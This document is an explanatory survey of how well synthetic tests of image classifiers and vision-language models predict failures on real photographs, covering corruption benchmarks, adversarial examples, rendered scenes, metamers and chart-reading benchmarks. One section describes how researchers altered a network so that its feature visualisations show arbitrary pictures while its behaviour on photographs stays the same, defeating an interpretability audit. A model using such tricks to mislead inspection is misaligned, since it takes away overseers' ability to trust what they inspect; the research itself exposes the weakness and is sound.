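The file format of test images can affect accuracy more than the corruption being tested. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise just before testing, but only 10% when they used the published files, which are JPEGs with light compression that people can hardly see. Averaged over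 all five strengths of this noise, the training seemed to raise accuracy by 27 percentage points on the uncompressed images and by 4 on the published files.

The other common artificial test searches for adversarial examples within a limit on how far each pixel value may move.

### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A model that is better at recognising objects will usually do better on every test, whether or not the images are altered. Comparing raw scores would therefore make almost any two tests look related. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, remove this effect by calculating how far a model's accuracy exceeds what its ordinary test score would predict.

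Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on some other test. Taori and colleagues fit a line through the results of standard models, which nobody had tried to make robust. If $\beta$ is the accuracy this line predicts, the effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, $\beta(a)=1.11a-20.2$ in percent, gives a rough example. (Taori and colleagues fit theirs on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100%.) A model that gets 76% on ImageNet should get about 64.2% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 66%, its effective robustness is 1.8 points. A second model that gets 85% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of about −0.2 points. The second model does better on the new photographs, but only because its ImageNet accuracy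 is higher.

A model can also get worse and still have high effective robustness. Suppose special training lowers the first model's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%. The line now predicts 48.6% on ImageNetV2, so a score of 50% gives an effective robustness of +1.4, even though the model has lost 16 points on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that the training causes, here −16 points. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

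### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 that use a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data, although these counts add up to 194, not 204.

The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, counting different file versions of the same corruption separately, and four attacks. The strongest attack of the kind described above could change each colour value by at most two of 256 steps. For comparison, seven tests used unaltered images. Four were new collections: ImageNetV2, the staged photographs of ObjectNet, and two sets of single frames from videos. Two more used the same videos but counted a model as wrong if it failed on any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The last was ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that an earlier model got wrong.

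Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new collections very well. For standard models, it explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on the other set of frames. Most methods for increasing robustness left models close to this trend. The main exceptions were some models trained on more data, and even their gains were small. One model's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another model, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than the trend predicted.

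The next table shows the correlation between effective robustness on artificial tests and on unaltered images, excluding the standard models. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

| Unaltered images | Correlation with average over corruptions | Correlation with average over small attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
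| Single frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single frames, YouTube | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst neighbouring frame, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, artificial robustness adds almost nothing to what a tester can predict from ordinary accuracy. The video results are different. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so it makes sense that a model trained to resist small changes would give more consistent answers on them. But these models start with lower accuracy. On the ImageNet videos, those based on ResNet-50 scored on average 8.5 points lower than the plain network on the worst neighbouring frame, despite their better effective robustness.

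The low correlation for ImageNetV2 is good evidence that corruption scores add little on that test set, but weak evidence that they would add little where models differ more. Nearly all the models are within a point or two of the line, and with 10,000 images, chance alone can move a score by about half a point, so there is little left for any artificial test to predict.

Averages also hide differences between corruptions. On ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.56 for the published brightness files but 0.08 for Gaussian noise. For fog, the correlation was −0.64 on the worst neighbouring frame in the ImageNet videos, so models that coped better with artificial fog tended to be less consistent from frame to frame. Taori and colleagues say that some individual corruptions may predict behaviour on particular kinds of photographs.

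A correlation still doesn't mean that training against a corruption will help on natural images. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1% of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12%. On the videos, it lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

Failures on altered images can seem to predict failures on new photographs much better if a study ignores ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on videos and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues later found correlations from 0.1 to 0.5, and they attribute the difference partly to ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores, and partly to more careful cleaning of the video frames.

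### Real blur, artworks and French shops

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) set out to challenge an early version of these findings. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry", which let them compare blur added by a program with blur produced by photographers by accident.

All the models in this table are versions of ResNet-50. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits. DeepAugment randomly changes the internal values of another network and passes the training images through it, which produces stranger distortions. Neither uses ImageNet-C's corruptions.

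| Training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckled noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Against small attacks | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix does slightly worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 7 points better on photographs with real blur. This advantage therefore can't come from better accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it is a clear case of transfer from artificial to natural images.

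However, the same combination gains 20 points on artificial blur, and only about a third of that improvement carries over to real blur. The ratio is roughly the same across all the models Hendrycks and colleagues compare, except the one trained against attacks. With 1,000 photographs, gaps of about a point between models could be chance, so AugMix and DeepAugment are effectively tied on real blur.

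They found a similar benefit on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The combination reduced the error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at about 8%. Many of these pictures are not natural images, although people made them for their own purposes rather than to test a model.

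Photographs from another country gave the opposite result. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from Google StreetView pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. The standard network misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same source. Pictures from an older camera raised the error to 28.6% and pictures from earlier years changed it even less, but pictures from France raised it to 56.7%.

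None of the training methods helped much on photographs of French shops. AugMix reduced the error to 55.4%, about as expected from its slightly better accuracy in North America, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. A test on clothing photographs showed the same pattern when the size, visibility or angle of the clothes changed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that French shops differ in their architecture and design, which texture distortions don't imitate.

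### How both findings can be true

Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often little or no transfer to natural images, while Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that transfer can occur. These claims are compatible, because the choice of new images matters more here than any difference between the teams' methods. The most direct evidence is in the final version of the study by Taori and colleagues, which includes the DeepAugment models. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but the same type of training gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

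Blur removes fine detail whether a lens or a program causes it, and cartoons lack the textures that networks rely on in photographs. Training on distorted images can teach a network to rely less on fine detail and texture. This may not help on ImageNetV2, because it probably differs from ImageNet mainly in which photographs annotators found easy to match to their labels.

Even if artificial and real blur were equivalent, blur might cause only a small share of the errors on new photographs. Suppose a shop classifier makes 10 more errors per 100 pictures in a new city, 2 from blur and 8 from unfamiliar shopfronts. A training method that halves the blur errors prevents one of those ten. A tester who looks only at the total could easily miss this improvement, even though the artificial test predicted it correctly.

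The low correlations therefore support only the conclusion that an average over many corruptions is a poor substitute for testing on new photographs. A particular artificial change may still be a good substitute for the same change when it occurs naturally.

### Random noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues found a close connection between the two kinds of artificial test. Take a linear classifier, which divides pixel space with a flat boundary, and add bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of a correctly classified photograph. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong, the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is

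$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point with a share $\mu$ of a standard bell curve below it. When $\mu$ is less than one half, this point is negative, so the distance is positive. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has.

The length of the whole noise pattern does depend on the number of pixels, and is typically about $\sigma\sqrt n$ for an image with $n$ values. A CIFAR-10 picture has $n=3{,}072$. If $\sigma=0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, while a typical noisy version is at 5.54. A change found by searching for an error can therefore be more than 20 times smaller than the random noise.

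Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured both the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. In one case, a network labeled a panda image "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise was added. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest image with the same error would be at a distance of 0.246, and their search found one at 0.189.

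They also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu<\tfrac12$ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem does not guarantee an error near the original image.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* raises an apparent objection, citing work in which networks resist random noise but remain vulnerable to attack. This is consistent with the formula. If the error rate in the example above fell to one in a million, few people would call the classifier sensitive to noise, but the nearest error would still be at a distance of 0.475, about a twelfth of the distance to a typical noisy image.

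This connection makes noise useful for checking claimed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. This check requires no search and would have given the defences' designers an early warning. It isn't conclusive, because one network trained on handwritten digits resisted small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

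Noise and changes found by search are both artificial, so these results don't show that either test predicts errors on new photographs. The two tests don't even predict results on every other artificial test. On the strongest contrast change, a CIFAR-10 network trained against small attacks was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a room

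Correlations between scores do not show whether a particular failure would also occur with physical objects. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *3DB* by recreating rendered scenes with real objects. Their program, 3DB, places 3D models of objects in simulated surroundings, varies properties such as angle, size, background or lighting, and records when a classifier fails.

The classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, did worse on coffee mugs when the inside of the mug was visible, so Leclerc and colleagues filled the simulated mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same whatever the liquid for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while water moved its answers towards "bucket" and "cup", and milk towards "pill bottle". Few collections of photographs would contain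 enough views of the same mug with different drinks to show this.

The physical test used a room and a set of objects for which the researchers had accurate digital models. For each object, they picked ten rendered scenes, five that the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They then placed the object in the room, used a phone app to match the rendered view as closely as they could, and took a photograph.

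The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Half of the rendered scenes were failures, so two unrelated results would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

This is strong evidence that the rendering did not cause most of the failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, probably because shiny surfaces are hard to simulate. Leclerc and colleagues had already adjusted the surface of each digital object by hand to make it more realistic.

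Simulated error rates can be wrong even when simulated and real results agree on individual scenes. In simple poses on a white background, ResNet-18 recognised the simulated bowl 17.5% of the time and the baseball 100% of the time. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 84% for bowls and 66% for baseballs. One digital bowl can't represent bowls in general, so a tester should be wary of comparing classes using only one digital object from each.

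The choice of five successes and five failures also matters. Suppose that in a random sample of simulated scenes, the classifier is right on 95%, and that 85% of both the successes and the failures carry over to the room. The physical error rate would then be

$$0.05\times0.85+0.95\times0.15=18.5\% ,$$

and more than three quarters of those errors would be in scenes where the simulation had predicted success. A simulator with this level of agreement would be a good source of failures to investigate but a poor basis for declaring the remaining scenes safe. The physical test also covered a single room and one small network, with scenes built to match the simulation, so 85% is not a general figure for how often simulated failures recur.

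### Changing the light and the camera

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the lighting and camera settings while taking photographs, whereas ImageNet-C uses a program to darken an image after a camera has recorded it. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off and with different sensor sensitivities (ISO), shutter speeds and lens openings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

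Since the picture on the screen stays the same, any difference between two shots comes from the light or the camera. The test set has 1,000 pictures, each shot with 27 manual settings and five times on automatic in each of the two lighting conditions, which gives 64,000 images.

Baek and colleagues report that the usual training on digitally altered images did not prepare models for all real changes in light and camera settings. Adding images with such changes to the training improved accuracy on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. This suggests that the two tests measure related abilities, but that a good score on digital corruptions can't replace testing with a camera.

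They also found that good camera settings can improve accuracy as much as using a larger model. The best settings for a network were not always those that people would choose for a pleasant picture. Test results from a camera's automatic mode therefore depend partly on what its manufacturer thinks looks good, which is appropriate if the deployed camera works the same way.

Between the darkest and brightest combinations of manual settings, the sensitivity differs by a factor of 64, the exposure time by 250 and the area of the lens opening by about 10. Together they change the recorded brightness by a factor of roughly 160,000, far more than one image file can show. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some images lost essential features. These images may not be valid, and averaging accuracy over all settings gives them much more weight than they would have among photographs taken with automatic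 exposure.

Photographing a screen leaves out other effects. Lamps can cause glare on the screen, but they can't cast a new shadow behind an object in the picture. A slow shutter brightens a still picture without blurring it, but would blur a road sign photographed from a moving car. ImageNet-ES-Diverse (2025), a successor, uses printed pictures and six lighting conditions, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adapting camera settings for vision-language models. Printed pictures reflect the room's light as many ordinary objects do, but they are still flat.

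### When an artificial test is a fair stand-in

The evidence that failures on altered images predict failures on new photographs is strongest when the alteration imitates something that happens to the deployed camera. Artificial blur is a reasonable substitute for real blur, at least for ranking models whose performance differs clearly. It is a poor substitute for the changes a model faces when it is used in another country, and an average over 15 corruptions doesn't correspond to any obvious real-world change.

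A tester can check altered images against a modest number of real photographs. To check artificial fog, the tester photographs road signs in real fog and in clear weather, then runs several versions of the classifier on both sets and on the artificial images. If the versions that lose the least accuracy in artificial fog also lose the least in real fog, after allowing for their accuracy in clear weather, the tester can use artificial fog to choose between similar versions. The error rate on artificial images may still differ from the real one, as the blur results show. The program that adds the fog should also save its images in the format the deployed system receives.

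For simulated driving scenes, testers can do the equivalent check by staging a sample of them on a closed road. The sample should include scenes the model handled correctly in the simulator, because otherwise testers can't learn how many failures the simulator misses.

Such a check applies only to the kind of model tested. Most of the correlations above come from classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs. Vision-language models learn from much larger web collections, which may already include blurred pictures, cartoons and foreign shopfronts. Models trained on more data were also the main exceptions in the study by Taori and colleagues. A tester who switches from a classifier to a vision-language model should therefore repeat the comparison with real photographs.

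Tests that search for small changes that fool a model are the least likely to represent ordinary photographs, except for neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues still warn against using their results to abandon research on adversarial examples, which they consider a real security problem. If an attacker can edit the files a model receives, the test is worth running even if it doesn't predict failures on new photographs.

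## Failures that natural photographs do not reveal

Some faults hardly show up on photographs at all. One reason is that accurate models have little room to differ. If $R(f)$ and $R(g)$ are the error rates of two models on the same distribution, the models can give different answers only where at least one of them is wrong, so

$$\Pr[f(x)\neq g(x)]\;\le\; R(f)+R(g).$$

Two classifiers that are both 99% accurate disagree on at most 2% of these images, however differently they work.

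Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give an example of a failure that natural photographs can hide. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore tell pets from wild animals by the traces each camera leaves in the picture. On photographs from the usual sources, it might even be more accurate than a network that relies on the animals' shapes.

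### Images made to split two models

Golan and colleagues create images on which two models clearly disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. Suppose model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. A program starts from static and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is model A's confidence that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if all four terms are high. If A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial from 0.75 upwards.

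The two models contradict each other on the finished image, so at least one must be wrong, and people can find out which by looking at it. The search therefore doesn't depend on the image keeping its original label, as an ordinary adversarial search does.

Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits, which makes 36 pairs. They showed 30 people 20 controversial images for each pair, along with 100 ordinary MNIST digits. People rated how likely each digit was to be present and could give all ten a rating of zero. The classifiers also rated each digit separately, so they too could reject all ten. Each classifier's score was the average correlation between its ratings and a person's.

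Most of the classifiers had learned only to map images to labels. When two of these classifiers disagreed about an image, it usually looked meaningless to people, much like the fooling images described earlier, although each classifier was confident that it contained a digit. Adding non-digit images to one network's training did not prevent this.

Of the classifiers, the analysis-by-synthesis model matched people best. It has a separate generative model for each digit and compares how well each one accounts for the image. When the search paired it with a label-only classifier, the resulting image was almost always a readable digit, and people gave it the same label as the analysis-by-synthesis model did.

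A second experiment compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with 60 people, who each rated 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. JEM-20, a network trained both to label images and to estimate how probable they are, matched people's ratings best. A network with the same architecture trained only to label images did worse. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did.

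The rankings changed on the ordinary images alone, where the analysis-by-synthesis model fell behind the label-only classifiers and the best match on CIFAR-10 was a network pretrained on ImageNet. About 88% of the images in each experiment were synthetic, so the overall rankings mostly reflect behaviour on those. A tester whose model will only ever receive photographs has little reason to prefer the overall winners. But testing only on photographs would not have revealed that several of the classifiers confidently classify meaningless patterns as digits.

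The method takes much more computation when there are many classes. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of labels for every pair of models, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000. Golan and colleagues suggest testing a sample of the combinations.

### Different images with the same internal response

Researchers can also look for hidden differences between people and a single model. *MAME*, a later paper on finding "metamers", explains that vision scientists use this word for physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to people as pure yellow light.

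Networks have metamers too. Suppose a door classifier measures only the average brightness in the middle of the picture. Any two images with the same average brightness in that region are metamers for this classifier, even if one shows a door and the other shows static.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generate such images for real networks. They record the activations, the numbers that a network computes at some stage $k$, for a natural image $x$. Then they start from static and adjust it until its activations at that stage are nearly the same:

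$$\text{minimise over } z:\quad \frac{\lVert a_k(z)-a_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert a_k(x)\rVert}.$$

Later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on, so if two images match at stage $k$, they also match in the final answer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of images match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

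They then asked people to sort metamers from ten networks into 16 categories, where guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. Five of the networks had learned from datasets larger than the standard ImageNet. For all ten, people found metamers from later stages harder to recognise, and their accuracy for the last stages was close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, but the networks still recognised them as accurately as the original photographs.

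This result is less surprising than it sounds. Every classifier has to give the same label to an enormous number of images, and nearly all of pixel space looks like static, so a search that starts from static may well end at an image that also looks like static. The result therefore mainly shows that these networks classify meaningless images as objects, not that they misclassify images people can recognise.

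Feather and colleagues also found the same problem in networks trained without labels, so labels aren't the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even the best metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images.

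Other networks' answers predicted well which metamers people would recognise. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. A tester could therefore use a second network to flag some of the metamers that people would not recognise, but it would miss any weakness the two networks share.

### Optimised images and behaviour on photographs

Researchers also optimise images to find out what a part of a network detects. In feature visualisation, they search for an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. If the image is full of feathers, they conclude that the unit detects feathers.

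Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this conclusion is wrong. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during feature visualisation. A new unit combines them:

$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big),$$

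where $k$ is a very large number. On a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network for classifying photographs. They could make the visualisations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, or about 200 fewer correct classifications among the 50,000 validation photographs. It fell because $E$ sometimes misclassified a photograph as synthetic.

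Geirhos and colleagues also built a version that does not need this classifier. Optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest level seen on photographs. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

The manipulated networks prove that good results on photographs do not determine what a network computes on other images. However many photographs a tester used, they could hardly tell the original Inception-V1 from the altered one. Adding common kinds of unusual images might not help either, since Geirhos and colleagues found that the manipulations didn't change behaviour on those.

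The same experiment also counts against relying on synthetic images alone. Someone who judged the altered network by its visualisations would be completely wrong about how it classifies photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against using feature visualisation to audit a network that somebody else trained.

Few testers will encounter a network that someone has altered in this way, so it matters more whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in an unaltered Inception-V1. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between the activations of two photographs from the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ that of two photographs from different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ that of a photograph and the visualisation for its class. They calculated

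$$s=\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

An $s$ of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation much like another photograph of that class, and 0 means that the visualisation is no more similar to that class than a photograph of something else is. Through the first two thirds of the layers, $s$ was close to 0, so a visualisation for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas were. $s$ rose only in the last third.

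This check covered one older network, one visualisation method and only units in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose a unit's output runs from 0 to 1 and someone knows which images produce the lowest and highest values. Any rule that predicts the other outputs from this information will be off by at least 0.5 on some image for some unit with the same two extremes, so its worst-case error is no better than that of always guessing 0.5. The theorem rules out a guarantee for neural networks in general, but visualisations may still be informative for a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then testing those with other methods.

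### Charts, diagrams and simple drawings

Metamers and optimised images would rarely reach a model by accident, but people regularly ask vision-language models about other images that aren't photographs, such as charts, scanned forms and screenshots. Thin lines, small gaps and exact positions matter more in these images than in most photographs.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested four leading models of the time on simple drawings. In the line task, each picture shows two lines, each made of two straight segments, and the model must say whether they cross zero, one or two times. In the circle task, it must say whether two filled circles overlap or touch. The full benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks. The table shows the four models' average accuracy and the best result.

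| Task | Guessing | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Decide whether two circles overlap or touch | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
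| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 77.84%. It had scored 90.8% on ChartQA, an established test of chart questions, but it miscounted the crossings in a quarter of the line drawings. A model can evidently answer many questions about a chart without reliably telling whether two of the chart's lines cross.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score 100% but did not measure this. The assumption is reasonable for most of the drawings, but in the smallest ones the narrowest gap between two circles is less than three pixels, so a person might have to look closely.

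All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. The likely reason is the Olympic logo, whose five rings are arranged in the same way. Familiarity also affected results on grids, where accuracy averaged 34% when the cells were empty and almost doubled when every cell contained a word, as in most real tables.

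To find out where the information gets lost, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output in two small open models. The classifier solved the line and circle tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoder had kept the necessary detail and the language model had failed to use it. The large commercial models may have failed for the same reason, but the experiment didn't include them.

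### How models from 2026 score

The original BlindTest is now nearly solved. According to the developer's figures in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, this fairly small open model scores 97.0%, and Google's Gemma4-31B scores 87.2%. Part of the improvement may come from training on similar drawings, because the BlindTest images and the code that generates them have been public since 2024. A tester can check this by drawing new pictures with other shapes and layouts.

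Success on BlindTest hasn't carried over fully to more complicated images. The same Qwen model scores 78.4% on CharXiv, which asks about charts from scientific papers, and 81.2% on CC-OCR, a test of reading text in images. It scores 70.3% on AndroidWorld, where a model has to operate phone apps, but its failures there can come from poor planning as well as from misreading the screen.

Some simple visual tasks also remained difficult for models current at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a benchmark of basic visual skills. In tracing lines through intersections, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. In counting 3D blocks, the best model scored 20.5%, while people scored 100%. Several newer models have come out since, so these scores may no longer reflect the best available.

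*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports that commercial models differ widely in how well they read the direction of symbols on eye charts. In their fast modes, GPT read 97.0% of the symbols correctly and Gemini 43.0%. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, GPT was nearly perfect, while the fast modes of Claude and Gemini were wrong almost every time. That chart separates the models as clearly as a controversial stimulus does, but finding it required no search.

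Gemini's fast mode also gave the same answer 96% of the time when asked again, so repeating a question does not protect against this kind of error. A quality estimate based on agreement between different models worked much better, tracking accuracy almost perfectly. More reasoning helped Grok and Gemini, whereas Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found no benefit from it on BlindTest in 2024.

Results on realistic charts are mixed too. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which uses figures from scientific papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.0% overall and GPT-5.2 78.4%. Gemini answered 89.2% of the counting questions correctly but only 70.0% of those about patterns. None of the other six models exceeded 53.4% on any type of question.

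Even the newest models make many mistakes on specialised charts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Chartography, the company's own benchmark of survival curves, contour maps and other professional graphics. The questions also require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so an error may have nothing to do with vision. A tester could separate these causes by asking the same question twice, once with the chart and once with its values written out as text. If the model is wrong only with the chart, it probably misread the picture.

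### Which synthetic failures matter in use

Many failures on synthetic images will never occur in use, which is a reasonable objection to testing on them. A car's camera won't record a metamer that looks like static, and if preventing that failure made the classifier worse at reading road signs, the car would be less safe. For ordinary driving, the tester would be right to leave the metamer out of the error rate. Failures on synthetic images can still matter for security, because an attacker can send prepared images to deployed systems through digital channels.

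However, a synthetic failure can have the same cause as failures that occur in practice. Suppose a search produces a strange pattern that the pet classifier calls a wild animal because it contains traces of a professional camera. Nobody will photograph that pattern, but the same reliance on camera traces could make the classifier call a wolf a pet when a hiker photographs it with a phone.

The most direct way to find out is to predict which ordinary images should fail and then test them. The tester would photograph pets and wild animals with both kinds of camera. If accuracy is 99% for the usual combinations and 70% for the swapped ones, camera traces probably cause errors in use, and the number of errors depends on how common the swapped combinations are. If accuracy is 99% on all four combinations, the strange pattern gives no reason to expect more errors on ordinary photographs of these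 animals.

Intermediate images can provide similar evidence. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the overlapping circles apart step by step, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100%. A tester can do the same with the lines in a chart, find the distance at which errors begin, and check how often lines in users' charts are that close. If they rarely are, the failure is real but has little effect on the error rate.

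It also helps to change the suspected cause and see whether both kinds of failure become rarer, because a correlation between them does not establish a shared cause. Across all the vision networks that Feather and colleagues compared, those that better resisted adversarial examples also had more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 networks that all had such training, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet also resisted attacks about equally well, yet one had much more recognisable metamers. The two weaknesses can therefore vary separately, and fixing one may not fix the other.

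A tester with access to the network's activations can use the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues as a quick check before anyone collects new photographs. The tester compares the activations for the synthetic image with those for ordinary images the model gets wrong, using ordinary images it gets right as a baseline. If the synthetic image resembles the failures no more than the successes in any layer, the errors are less likely to share a cause. A strong resemblance is weaker evidence because different computations can produce similar activations, so the tester would still need to see the predicted errors on ordinary images.

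## Measuring what a restriction hides and how many images are needed

Any restriction on a test set, such as a file size limit or a vote by annotators, will drop some images that the deployed model has to process. A tester can measure how much this matters by applying the restriction to a random sample of deployment images and saving the images it drops.

### Errors among kept and dropped images

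Every deployment image is either kept or dropped, so the overall error rate has two parts:

$$P(\text{fail})=P(\text{fail}\mid\text{kept})\,P(\text{kept})+P(\text{fail}\mid\text{dropped})\,P(\text{dropped}).$$

The restricted test estimates only $P(\text{fail}\mid\text{kept})$, the failure rate among images the filter keeps. Running the filter on unlabelled deployment images shows what share of them it drops. Estimating the failure rate among the dropped images requires labelling some of them.

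Suppose a camera records a million images. The model has a 20% error rate on the 10,000 that are noisy night shots and a 2% error rate on the other 990,000. A limit on code length removes 90% of the noisy images, because compressors can't shorten noise, and 5% of the others. Within each group, the limit is equally likely to remove images the model gets right and images it gets wrong.

| Images | Number | Errors |
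|---|---|---|
| Night, kept | 1,000 | 200 |
| Night, dropped | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Other, kept | 940,500 | 18,810 |
| Other, dropped | 49,500 | 990 |
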